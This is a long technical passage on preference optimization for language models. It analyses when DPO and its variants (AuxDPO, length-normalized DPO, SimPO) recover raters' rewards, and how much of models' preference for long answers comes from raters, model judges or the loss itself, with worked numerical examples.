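Pooled choices can also fail to fit Bradley-Terry even when every rater follows it. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups of raters. The first group's rewards for responses A, B and C are 6, 1 and 4, and the second group's are 3, 9 and 4. Pooling their labels gives the following rates.

| Comparison | Group 1 | Group 2 | Pooled | Pooled log-odds |
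|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 99.3% | 0.2% | 49.8% | −0.01 |
| B over C | 4.7% | 99.3% | 52.0% | 0.08 |
| A over C | 88.1% | 26.9% | 57.5% | 0.30 |

Bradley-Terry would require log-odds of 0.07 for A over C, not 0.30. Because the logistic function is curved, the average of two choice probabilities is not the choice probability at the average reward gap. The misfit can be tiny when groups have similar tastes. Suppose one group assigns three options rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and the other assigns them 1, 2 and 4. From the pooled rates for the second option over the first and the third over the second, Bradley-Terry predicts that people choose the third over the first 91.9% of the time. The actual rate is 91.7%.

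B has the highest average reward in the table's example, but whether DPO favors it depends on how the developer collected the data. If A and B appear equally often, raising C's share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% moves DPO's first choice from B to A. More data would not help, because the result already assumes an unlimited amount. Noise matters too. For identical raters, doubling the noise has the same effect as a larger β. For these two groups, with all three responses sampled equally, it moves DPO's first choice from A back to B. (Noise that varies only from prompt to prompt is milder, since the log-odds within each prompt still add up.)

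A mixed crowd can even pass the score test. For example, suppose three equally large groups judge summaries. The first gives long summaries a reward of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second swaps the rewards for long and short, and the third gives medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries have a higher average reward than medium ones, 1.33 against 1. Yet medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons with each of the others, and long and short ones tie. These pooled rates fit Bradley-Terry exactly, with medium summaries ahead by 0.013. DPO would therefore slightly favor medium summaries, which no group strongly prefers, and no test on the pooled rates could reveal a problem.

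Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous labels. In another of their examples, nine raters in ten slightly prefer one response, giving it a reward 0.5 above the alternative's, and the tenth finds it offensive, giving it a reward 10.5 below. The response's average reward is 0.6 below the alternative's, yet it wins 56% of comparisons. It would win the same 56% if every rater preferred it by 0.24, so the win rate doesn't determine which response has the higher average reward.

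Knowing who gave each label helps. If every group labels every pair, one can keep only the pairs on which all groups agree. Among these pairs, the odds that a response is preferred are the product of the groups' odds. The logarithm of these odds is therefore the sum of the groups' reward gaps, and dividing it by the number of groups gives the average gap. This method discards the other pairs, but Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, any direct loss of this type that finds the right policy must ignore the disagreements. They tested the method on Llama-3-8B with simulated raters who preferred long, short or medium-length texts. The trained policy's implicit rewards agreed with the average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for DPO.

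It is less clear how often real disagreement has these effects. Shirali and colleagues studied 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, with respondents grouped by party. They found that sampling the options differently could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. But they report that the Borda ranking matched the ranking by average reward in most cases.

### A reward the policy cannot express

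DPO can fail even when all raters share one reward and follow Bradley-Terry exactly. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, and an update that changes the probability of one response changes others as well. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that, in this case, DPO selects, from the rewards the model can express, the one whose predicted choice rates are closest to the true ones, as measured by KL divergence with each pair weighted by its number of comparisons in the data.

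The paper's example has three responses, best, middle and worst, with rewards 3, 2 and 1. The policy has a single adjustable number θ and gives them probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so each response starts at one third. Any update that makes the middle response more likely makes the best one less likely. The implicit reward gap is βθ for middle over worst, −βθ for best over worst and −2βθ for best over middle. The true gaps are 1, 2 and 1, so the first comparison pulls θ up and the other two pull it down.

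If nearly all the data compare middle with worst, DPO sets βθ close to 1. With β = 10, the probability of the best response falls from 33.3% to 30.1%, that of the middle one rises to 36.7%, and the average reward drops from 2 to 1.97. Reinforcement learning on the correct reward would choose θ ≈ −0.05 and raise the average reward to about 2.02. This failure requires lopsided data, since DPO moves θ in the right direction when the three comparisons are equally common. If best-worst and best-middle comparisons are equally common, DPO moves θ in the wrong direction only when middle-worst comparisons outnumber each of them by more than about 3.6 to 1.

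The triangle-curl is zero throughout this example, and a more flexible policy would solve the problem. The error here corresponds to the capacity term in the bound of Wills and colleagues, whereas a network of any size would fail on the typo example.

AuxDPO, Gopalan and colleagues' repair to DPO, adds an adjustable offset to each response's implicit reward during training. By the target test, such an offset would normally change what the policy maximizes, so AuxDPO allows only offsets that leave the reinforcement-learning solution unchanged, at least for large β. In the example, the best and middle responses must share one offset u, while the worst can have any offset. Matching the true rewards then requires −βθ + u = 3 and βθ + u = 2, which gives βθ = −0.5. This is the reinforcement-learning answer, and it does not depend on how often each comparison occurs in the data. The trained policy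 keeps θ and discards the offsets.

For large models, the method enforces the restriction only approximately, through a penalty. Llama-3.1-8B trained this way on general preference data correctly answered 39.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, compared with 27.1% with DPO and 25.4% without preference training. Gopalan and colleagues also report a clear advantage over DPO when they trained only the last layer or a small set of added parameters, which is expected if limited capacity is the cause. The offsets may also help in other ways, such as by absorbing odd labels.

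### When the starting model prefers the loser

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* traces another problem to the reference policy. It argues that DPO matches reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older two-stage method, only under the hidden assumption that the best policy under RLHF gives each winning response a higher probability than the losing one.

This can fail even for a clear winner. The log ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's under the best policy equals the reference policy's log ratio plus the reward gap divided by β. In the late-assignment example, the reference policy gave the polite, blunt and rude replies probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. With β = 0.5, the polite reply ended well ahead. With β = 2, the best policy gives the three replies probabilities of 0.34, 0.41 and 0.25, so the blunt reply is still more likely than the polite one.

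For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, the paper counts 45.5% of training pairs as violations. The reward term averages only 0.20, while the reference policy's log-probability differences have a standard deviation of 46.7. Much of that spread probably comes from differences in length. We would expect a violation rate near one half if a response's raw probability had little to do with its quality.

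However, the claim that DPO and RLHF then have different optima does not hold. To prove it, *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* starts from the RLHF optimum, raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, and observes that DPO's loss falls. But this counts only the records in which that response won. When 73% of raters prefer the polite reply, widening the gap in its favor from 1 to 1.5 lowers the loss on their records from 0.31 to 0.20. It also raises the loss on the other 27% from 1.31 to 1.70, so the average rises from 0.58 to 0.60. The same argument would imply different optima even when the assumption holds, since the loss on winning records always falls as the gap widens. The paper acknowledges in one appendix that the substitution behind DPO is valid either way, and in another that RLHF's optimum prefers the loser in the same cases as DPO's. With Bradley-Terry raters,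 unlimited data and a flexible policy, the two methods agree without the extra assumption.

In practice, though, DPO training can reduce the loss for a long time while the model remains more likely to write the losing response than the winning one. DPO scales each update by σ(−Δ), which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as Δ grows. If the winner starts 46.7 below the loser in log-probability and β = 0.1, Δ must reach 4.7 before the winner becomes more probable, and by then the factor has fallen to about 0.01.

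The proposed remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization, is unrelated to the earlier loss that is also abbreviated CPO. It deliberately changes the target by adding a bonus to the RLHF objective for giving winners more probability than losers. In the loss, the bonus becomes a margin of γ[1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)]. For a 100-token response with an average log-probability of −1 per token, 1/π_ref is about 10⁴³, so a usable version presumably rescales these probabilities.

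On AlpacaEval 2, which has a language model compare answers, the method won 26.6% of comparisons after adjustment for length, against 25.1% for DPO. The difference was much larger when the researchers trained the reference policy on rejected answers from 20% of the data, with the method scoring 27.6% and DPO 17.2%. This supports the margin as a way to recover from a poor reference policy, independently of the theorem.

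### What a patch inherits and what it can add

Any fix that still compares one score per response is subject to the floor from triangle-curl. Any fix trained on anonymous labels still has the problem of mixed raters, because the data don't identify who gave each label. If a fix keeps the KL penalty, its optimal policy can also give some losing responses higher probability than the winning ones, because the penalty favors policies close to the reference.

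The effect of these fixes on misfit from limited capacity is harder to predict. Dividing by length or dropping the reference policy changes which rewards a given network can express, so it may reduce or worsen the misfit. Weights also matter more here than for a single pair. When no policy can fit all pairs at once, weights help determine which pairs it fits badly, even if they leave each pair's own best gap unchanged, just as the comparison counts did in the example of Gopalan and colleagues.

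One can find the defects a patch adds by testing it under conditions where DPO has none. With identical Bradley-Terry raters, unlimited comparisons and a policy that can express any reward, DPO recovers every reward gap, and its policy maximizes the raters' reward minus the KL penalty. If a patched loss recovers different gaps under these conditions, or its policy maximizes something else, the patch is responsible. The difference may be intentional, as with a length penalty for raters who overvalue long answers, but then the case for the patch depends on evidence about those raters.

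## How much of the preference for long answers comes from raters?

Models trained on preferences tend to write long answers, for at least four possible reasons. Raters may value the extra detail in longer answers. People, or the models that often label pairs in their place, may use length as a shortcut for judging quality. The preferred answers in a dataset may happen to be longer, for instance because the stronger of two models also wrote more. And the loss may lengthen answers regardless of the labels. Shortening the answers removes something raters want if they value the detail, but it may correct a mistake in the other three cases.

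### Small differences in the data, large ones in the output

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from the older two-stage method came from longer answers. They trained Llama-7B models on three datasets: web questions with human labels, technical questions with labels derived from upvotes, and dialogues with synthetic labels. On the web questions, training lengthened the average answer from 100 tokens to 230.

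To separate length from other improvements, one study grouped answers by length into 20-token bins and measured how much the reward rose within each bin after training. These gains made up 2% of the total reward gain on web questions, 27% on dialogues and 53% on technical questions, where answers had started close to the length limit. The 2% is uncertain because few bins held answers from both before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept lengths before and after training closer together, the share on web questions was 15%.

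They then replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. Model judges preferred the length-trained models' answers to the starting model's in 56% of comparisons on web questions (58% after ordinary training), 59% on technical questions (58%) and 64% on dialogues (63%). The judges' preference for length cannot fully explain these results, because on web questions the longest of eight samples from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the length-trained model's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56%.

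The labels favored length only mildly. The longer answer won 55.7% of the web-question pairs, 59.6% of the technical pairs and 63.1% of the dialogue pairs. Yet among answers to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often at each length difference. The correlation disappeared on the web and technical questions but was still 0.62 on the dialogues. Balancing also cut the accuracy of the web-question reward model from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. The models' most confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favored the longer answer.

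DPO also lengthens answers by much more than the length gap in the preference data. In the dialogue data that Park and colleagues used, winning answers averaged 79.6 tokens and losing ones 75.7. In their summarization data, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The DPO-trained models' answers averaged about twice the length of those in the data, well outside its usual range. The answers grew longer as β shrank.

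Growth of this kind does not by itself show that the loss is at fault, because DPO can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong one in the policy even when it works as intended. Suppose raters pick the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55.7% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.23. The best policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer by exp(0.23/β), or about 10 when β is 0.1. If the reference policy wrote each answer half the time, the trained policy would write the longer one 91% of the time. With β = 0.5, it would do so 61% of the time.

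### What people choose when only length changes

Longer answers usually say more, so ordinary preference data cannot separate a preference for length from a preference for content. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to vary length alone. They took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models, and had GPT-4o answer each one. GPT-4o then lengthened each answer and shortened the result, with instructions each time to change nothing else. Three crowdworkers compared the two rewrites in each pair. Comparing two rewrites, instead of a rewrite and the original, reduces the influence of rewriting itself.

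Human majorities preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs. Four reward models, all trained on a widely used preference dataset, scored it higher in 60.1%. The human figure comes from the 89 pairs left after excluding ties and evenly split votes, so it could be off by about ten percentage points, which would still leave it below half.

DPO fits individual choices, though, and majority votes exaggerate the raters' leaning. If raters voted independently with a common leaning, the reported majority rate would correspond to 39% of individual votes going to the longer version. The reported agreement rate also implies that all three raters chose the same version in only about one pair in six. The rewriting was imperfect too, since the longer answer in the paper's example, on the benefits of exercise, adds new information: a recommended 30 minutes a day and a remark about cortisol. The result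 is reasonable evidence that crowdworkers do not reward padding, but weak evidence about how strongly they dislike it.

In ordinary data, people lean toward longer answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest difference in length between chosen and rejected responses, and reports that length alone cannot distinguish them. Both findings can hold if people choose longer answers for their content. A reward model trained on this data could then learn to reward length itself, and would overrate padded answers, which are longer without containing more.

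Experts may behave differently. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practicing lawyers compared legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had been instructed to write at one of three levels of quality. The lawyers preferred the document with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, but those documents also tended to be longer. The researchers therefore regenerated the weaker documents to be longer than the stronger ones, and returning lawyers judged 300 of the new pairs.

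The estimate assumes that being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the other differences keep their effects. Under these assumptions, about 66% of the better document's advantage above chance is associated with length. If the same share applied to the overall rate, the better document would win about 56% of comparisons at equal length.

Yang and colleagues caution that this association need not be a bias, because a lawyer needs more words to cover edge cases and competing readings. A longer regenerated document may also contain more of value. But the lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison, compared with 4.7 minutes to score a document against a list of criteria, and Yang and colleagues suggest that some of the time saved may come from shortcuts such as favoring the longer text.

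*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that preferred clinical answers are systematically longer than rejected ones, even when they are no better on the criteria that matter for safety. This doesn't show that length caused the choices, because longer answers may also seem clearer or kinder.

### Models that stand in for people

Developers often have a language model label the pairs because this costs much less than hiring people. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to compare answers that one model wrote to the same creative prompts. When the difference in length was large, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer. The researchers did not call this a bias, because the longer answers could have been better. They argued that a judge meant to replace people should agree with them, even if they aren't neutral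 about length.

GPT-4's agreement with human labels on dialogues was high when people had chosen the longer answer and low when they had chosen the shorter one. A score based on the difference between the two agreement rates was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5, where zero means equal agreement.

But a judge with the same preferences as people would also fail this test. Suppose people and the judge each pick the longer answer 60% of the time, independently, on every pair. The judge then agrees with 60% of the human choices of longer answers and 40% of the human choices of shorter ones, a difference of 0.2. So part of the reported bias may be people's own preference for longer answers. The same difference, measured between two sets of human labels, would be a better baseline than zero.

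Later work holds quality fixed in other ways. *AudioJudge* (2025) used pairs of spoken answers that people had rated as ties, and every audio model it tested still favored the longer answer. However, ties made up only about 20% of the data, and the bias barely affected how the systems ranked. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated padding from completeness by using some pairs in which the longer answer had added filler and others in which the shorter answer was a truncated version of the longer. All five judges usually preferred the complete answer to the truncated one, with accuracies between 0.88 and 1.00. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o penalized filler, while other judges favored length regardless of content.

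Judges also differ in how their choices depart from people's. According to *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which collected human preferences between long-form answers, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 tended to choose the longer answer when they disagreed with people. Llama 4 chose the longer and shorter answers about equally often in such cases.

Two large studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared medical answers to the same question under the same judge, adjusting for the model that wrote each answer and the order of presentation. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a ranking 1.31 places better and a score 0.59 higher. In longer simulated conversations, the difference reached three places. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of general questions, and found a correlation between length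 difference and verdict below 0.011 for every judge.

The correlations may not mean what they appear to mean. With the benchmark's 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically move a correlation by about 0.02, so it is surprising that 21 values are this close to zero, even given that the judges saw the same pairs. Norman and colleagues presented each pair in both orders. If an analysis records verdicts by position and does not swap the length difference along with the answers, a real length effect cancels out. *Judging the Judges* avoids this by mapping each verdict back to the longer answer. Zero is also the wrong standard if the benchmark's longer answers are better on average. The medical study has the opposite weakness, because its adjustments do not remove differences in content between two answers by the same model.

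Reward models can also prefer shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones on grade-school math problems, both when the correct solution was concise and when it was verbose. The researchers made the verbose versions by having a model expand solutions to at least two or three times their length without changing the answer.

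| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct solution | Accuracy, verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model favored long answers, while all four newer ones did better when the correct solution was short. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models from the same Skywork family were among those that favored padded answers to general questions. So the direction of the bias seems to depend on the task as well as the model, and a correction fitted to chat could make the bias worse in mathematics.

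Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by retraining the reward models with 1,000 added pairs in which a padded answer lost. The rate at which the models preferred longer versions fell by 15 points, toward the human rate, but their disagreement with people on individual pairs fell by only 3.4 points (95% interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0).

### What the loss adds

The loss's effect on length is harder to measure, because the length of a policy's answers also depends on the labels. Park and colleagues computed DPO's implicit reward for answers in the training data and for answers the trained policy wrote. In the training data, the reward had little or no correlation with length. On the policy's own answers, length explained 30–46% of the reward's variance. They conclude that the length problem arises when the policy writes answers unlike those in the training data,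 much as a policy exploits errors in a separate reward model.

Some of that correlation may come from how reward is measured. For text sampled from the policy, the expected log-ratio at each token is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative. Except at the exact optimum, the implicit reward therefore tends to grow with length, even if raters don't care about length.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of the training method. It took all its training signals from one reward model, which its developers had designed to resist length bias. DPO and SimPO trained only on which response won, while REBEL and the paper's own method, QRPO, trained on the numerical rewards. REBEL fits the difference between two responses' log-ratios to the difference between their rewards, and QRPO fits each response's log-ratio to a rescaled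 reward.

Implicit rewards rose with answer length in the policies trained with DPO and SimPO, but not in those trained with REBEL and QRPO. SimPO shortened answers overall, but among its answers, implicit reward still rose with length about as steeply as under DPO. The reward model was the same throughout, so its scoring cannot explain the difference. Summing log-ratios over tokens cannot explain it either, because REBEL also sums them.

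Matrenok and colleagues conjecture that the robust signal is lost when rewards become binary preferences. This is plausible, since a single label per pair doesn't determine how large DPO's reward gap should be. Training may then widen gaps wherever that is easiest, and a long response has more tokens whose probabilities can shift. However, the analysis compared the best model from each method, each with its own learning rate and β, so it doesn't fully isolate the effect of the loss.

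*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* reports that changing DPO's loss made answers 10–40% shorter and improved performance. This shows that the loss can control length, but not that the original loss caused the excess length, because a changed loss can also suppress a real preference for long answers in the labels.

### Estimating a win rate at equal length

Many claims about length fixes rest on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Its original developers did not control for length, because people in the data they analyzed had shown biases similar to the judge's. Model developers could then raise their scores by making their models more verbose. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers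 were as long as the baseline's.

They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. In simplified notation,

P(model beats baseline) = σ(A + φ·tanh(d/s) + B·g(x)).

Here A is the general difference in quality between the two models, d is the difference in length on this instruction, s is the standard deviation of d, and φ is the strength of the length effect. Because tanh levels off for large values, the hundredth extra sentence counts for less than the first. The last term allows for instructions that are harder for the baseline. In it, g(x) is the difficulty of instruction x, and B is how differently that difficulty affects the two models. The length-controlled win rate is the model's average prediction over all instructions with the middle term removed.

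Suppose A is 0.3, φ is 0.8 and the instruction term is zero. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the predicted win rate is σ(0.3 + 0.8 × 0.76) ≈ 71%. Without the length term it is σ(0.3) ≈ 57%.

The adjustment makes the benchmark much harder to game. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its ordinary win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for a real improvement was modest (p = 0.07). If the improvement is real, the judge favored long answers more than the voters did.

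The result shows the effect of equalizing length only if two assumptions hold. The first is that length adds the same amount to the log-odds for every instruction. The second is that, after the adjustment for difficulty, nothing else makes a model's answers both longer and more likely to win. If a model's longer answers also contain more useful content, the second assumption fails, and the regression attributes some of the effect of that content to length.

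Dubois and colleagues show the problem with a deliberate attack. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and kept those that were much better than the baseline's answers and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to shortness, so the controlled win rate was 25.9% when the real one was 3.7%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced the controlled rate to 12.2%.

Comparing answers at equal length may also be wrong. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier work that divides a judge's win rate into desirability, which does not depend on length, and the amount of information, which does. That work attributes longer answers' wins mainly to the information they contain. It proposes matching answers' lengths before the judge compares them. This avoids the regression but still leaves out any value that comes from saying more.

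The length term also fails the score test, for the same reason a capped length difference does. Because tanh levels off, the term comparing answers A and C generally doesn't equal the sum of the terms comparing A with B and B with C. No length penalty on individual responses can therefore reproduce the length term.

### When removing length corrects an error

Suppose raters favor longer answers by 0.5 in log-odds, where 0.3 reflects detail they want and 0.2 comes from a shortcut they would reject if somebody pointed it out. Removing the 0.2 corrects an error, but removing all 0.5 makes the policy worse by the raters' own standards. Ordinary preference pairs can show at most the total, however many are collected. Separating the two parts requires other evidence, such as choices between longer and shorter versions with the same content, or a second judgment after raters learn that one answer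 is padded.

The standard is simpler for model judges, because their preferences matter only as a substitute for people's. If a judge rewards padding that people reject, a correction is justified, but it should remove only the difference between the judge's length effect and people's, which may not be the judge's whole length effect. The same holds for a reward model that exaggerates a mild pattern in its data. Lengthening caused by the loss can be corrected without consulting raters, since they never expressed a preference for it. The right length in that case is the one the policy would produce if it fitted the raters' reward exactly.

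Adjusting human labels for length requires more care. If crowdworkers already reject padding, as the rewriting experiment suggests, a general penalty on length mostly removes credit they meant to give for content. Nobody yet knows how much of the length effect the lawyers would endorse. Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, suggests that length is probably irrelevant when the aim is to prevent harm but may carry useful information when the aim is to help, and urges more caution in adjusting preferences that people expressed than in adjusting labels from a model.

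## Does dividing by response length keep the choice model?

*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian and Lin, 2024) introduced length-normalized DPO, which keeps the reference policy and divides each response's log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. Developers still use it. For example, *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes training with it at β = 5.

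The usual argument for dividing by length is that DPO's implicit reward tends to rise with length, which gives long answers an artificial advantage. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) repeat this argument in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*. According to *Limite 1B*, dividing by length puts both responses' rewards on a per-token scale and removes this bias. The change leaves the Bradley-Terry model of the rater intact but alters what the policy maximizes.

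### One score per response, as before

Write |y| for the number of tokens in response y. The implicit reward under length-normalized DPO is

u(y) = (β/|y|) · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

and the loss on a pair is −log σ(u(y_w) − u(y_l)). The curve is still logistic, so the implied link is still Bradley-Terry. Each score depends on one response and its own length, so the log-odds around any triangle sum to zero. The lengths are also known before the rater chooses. The loss therefore passes the link, score and timing tests, and if 73% of raters prefer the polite reply to the blunt one, it recovers a gap of 1, just as DPO does.

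Keeping the choice model depends on dividing each log-ratio by that response's own length. Dividing the whole gap by the pair's average length would fail the score test. Suppose three responses have log-ratios of 2, 1 and 0 and lengths of 100, 100 and 300 tokens. The log-odds around the triangle would then sum to 0.01β + 0.005β − 0.01β = 0.005β instead of zero.

Dividing by response length changes the meaning of a tie. If raters like two responses equally, ordinary DPO gives them the same total log-ratio, while length-normalized DPO gives them the same average log-ratio per token. For example, if a 100-token response has a total log-ratio of 2, an equally liked 200-token response also has a total of 2 under DPO, but a total of 4 under the normalized loss.

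### What the policy maximizes

With Bradley-Terry raters, unlimited data and a flexible policy, the fit makes u(y) equal to r(x, y) − c, where c is the same for every response to the prompt. Solving for the policy gives

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(|y|·(r(x, y) − c)/β).

In ordinary DPO, the unknown constant c changes every probability by the same factor, so it disappears when we rescale the probabilities to sum to one. With length normalization, c is multiplied by the response's length, so it affects long responses more. We cannot determine c from the comparisons, because it cancels from every pair. But the probabilities must sum to one, and their sum falls steadily as c rises, so for a finite set of responses exactly one value of c meets this requirement.

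This policy maximizes

(average of |y|·r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)) / (average of |y|),

where both averages are over responses from π. To see why, call the numerator V and the denominator L. For a fixed c, V − cL is the usual KL-penalized objective with |y|(r − c) as the reward. Its highest possible value is β log Z, where Z is the sum of π_ref·exp(|y|(r − c)/β) over all responses. We chose c to make that sum equal to 1, so the highest value is zero. Every policy therefore has V ≤ cL, or V/L ≤ c, and only the policy above reaches equality. The constant c is the best achievable value of the ratio.

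The ratio has a natural meaning if r measures quality per token. Then |y|·r is the total quality of a response, and the policy maximizes total quality minus the penalty for leaving the reference, all divided by the number of tokens written. This could suit a developer with a fixed limit on tokens, if raters judge answers by their average quality. If r already measures how much raters like the whole answer, multiplying it by length gives long answers extra weight that doesn't come from the raters' preferences.

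Responses with a reward above the constant c become more likely than under the reference, and those with a reward below it become less likely. For a given reward, the change is larger for longer responses. In effect, each response has its own KL coefficient, β/|y|. At β = 5, this is 0.05 for a 100-token response and 0.01 for a 500-token one.

So there is no single conversion between the two versions of β. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cautions that numerically calibrating the per-token and per-response coefficients does not imply equal KL regularization. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) raised β from 0.005 to 2.0 when they added length normalization. Their responses averaged about 360 tokens, so a response of average length had a coefficient of 2.0/360, or about 0.0056, close to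 the original 0.005. But the coefficient would be 0.02 for a 100-token response and 0.002 for a 1,000-token response.

### Equally liked answers with unequal probabilities

Take three possible responses, with a uniform reference policy and β = 10.

| Response | Tokens | Reward | Reference | Length-normalized DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, good | 10 | 1 | 33% | 39% |
| Long, good | 20 | 1 | 33% | 46% |
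| Short, poor | 10 | 0 | 33% | 14% |

To find c, let t = exp(1 − c). The probabilities are t/3, t²/3 and t/(3e), so they sum to one when t² + 1.37t = 3. This gives t ≈ 1.18 and c ≈ 0.84. Raters like the two good responses equally and the reference policy gives them the same probability, yet the trained policy makes the longer one more likely. Ordinary DPO with β = 1, which matches the normalized coefficient for a 10-token response, would give the three responses probabilities of 42%, 42% and 16%.

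Length normalization doesn't always favor long responses. If the 20-token response has reward 0 instead, the probabilities become 62% for the good response, 15% for the long poor one and 23% for the short poor one. The longer of two equally poor responses now loses more.

These effects need not cancel out. Suppose there are four responses, a good and a poor one at each of two lengths, so that quality is unrelated to length. With a uniform reference, the two long responses together get 53% of the probability at β = 10 and 57% at β = 5, compared with 50% under ordinary DPO. The long good response gains more than the long poor one loses because the exponential curves upward.

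Ahrabian and Lin nevertheless report that length-normalized DPO reduces average response length, and Wu and Echarghaoui repeat the finding. Since the ideal policy need not give shorter responses, the reduction probably comes from how training behaves with limited data. If a network learns a polite tone by raising every token's log-probability by the same amount, long polite answers get higher implicit rewards than short ones under DPO, and further training has to undo this when raters like both equally. Under the normalized loss, polite answers of any length already get the same implicit reward. Normalization could therefore help a network generalize when quality is spread evenly through a response. This is a reasonable argument for normalization, but it is about how networks learn rather than how people choose.

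*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes another patch motivated by the missing constant. It argues that training sometimes lowers the probability of preferred responses because DPO's loss has no term for the requirement that probabilities sum to one. It adds a penalty that keeps each pair's total length-normalized probability close to its original value. This may stabilize training, but the best policy often has to change that total. In the three-response example, the combined probability of the two good responses rises from 67% to 86%, and their total length-normalized probability rises from 1.84 to 1.87. The penalty would oppose the second increase.

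### Averaging the penalty instead

It is tempting to read length-normalized DPO as the ordinary objective with the KL penalty averaged over tokens. The policy would then maximize the average of

r(x, y) − (β/|y|) · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

At the maximum, subject to the probabilities summing to one, the derivative with respect to each π(y|x) equals a constant λ:

r(x, y) − u(y) − β/|y| = λ.

The term β/|y| comes from differentiating the logarithm. In the ordinary objective, the corresponding term is β for every response, so it cancels when we compare two of them. Here it doesn't cancel unless the lengths are equal. The reward gap is

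r(x, a) − r(x, b) = u(a) − u(b) + β/|a| − β/|b|,

and length-normalized DPO leaves out the last two terms. Its policy would maximize the averaged objective only if we added a bonus of β/|y| to each reward, which favors short responses.

Without that bonus, the averaged penalty favors long responses even when the rewards don't. Suppose a 10-token and a 20-token response have equal rewards, and the reference policy produces each half the time. The policy that maximizes the averaged objective produces the longer one 65% of the time. The result is the same for any β, and for lengths of 100 and 200. This can happen because the averaged penalty is not a KL divergence and can be negative, so a policy can score higher by moving away from the reference policy even when it gains no reward. In the three-response example, the averaged penalty gives probabilities of 28%, 62% and 10%, instead of 39%, 46%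 and 14%.

### SimPO and the uniform reference

SimPO's implicit reward is (β/|y|) log π(y|x), with no reference policy. Without its margin, SimPO is exactly length-normalized DPO with a reference policy that picks every token uniformly at random. If the vocabulary has M tokens, including the one that ends a response, this reference gives response y probability M^(−|y|). Its average log-probability per token is −log M for every response, so the reference term cancels when two responses are compared.

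Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaDPO*, also describe SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference, and Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, mention the same reading in a footnote. *AlphaDPO* also derives SimPO's margin from the reference by setting γ = β(log U(y_w|x) − log U(y_l|x)), where U is uniform over the vocabulary, and treats this as a constant.

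The margin that supposedly comes from a uniform reference is constant only if all pairs have the same difference in length. With a vocabulary of M = 100,000 tokens, log M is about 11.5. At β = 0.1, the margin is −46 when the winner is 40 tokens longer than the loser, 46 when it is 40 tokens shorter, and zero when the lengths match. After length normalization, it is always zero. In reply to a related worry, Wu and colleagues say that winning and losing responses have different probabilities because a reward model scored them differently. But a distribution that depends on those scores is not uniform. The uniform reference therefore explains SimPO's missing reference term but not its margin.

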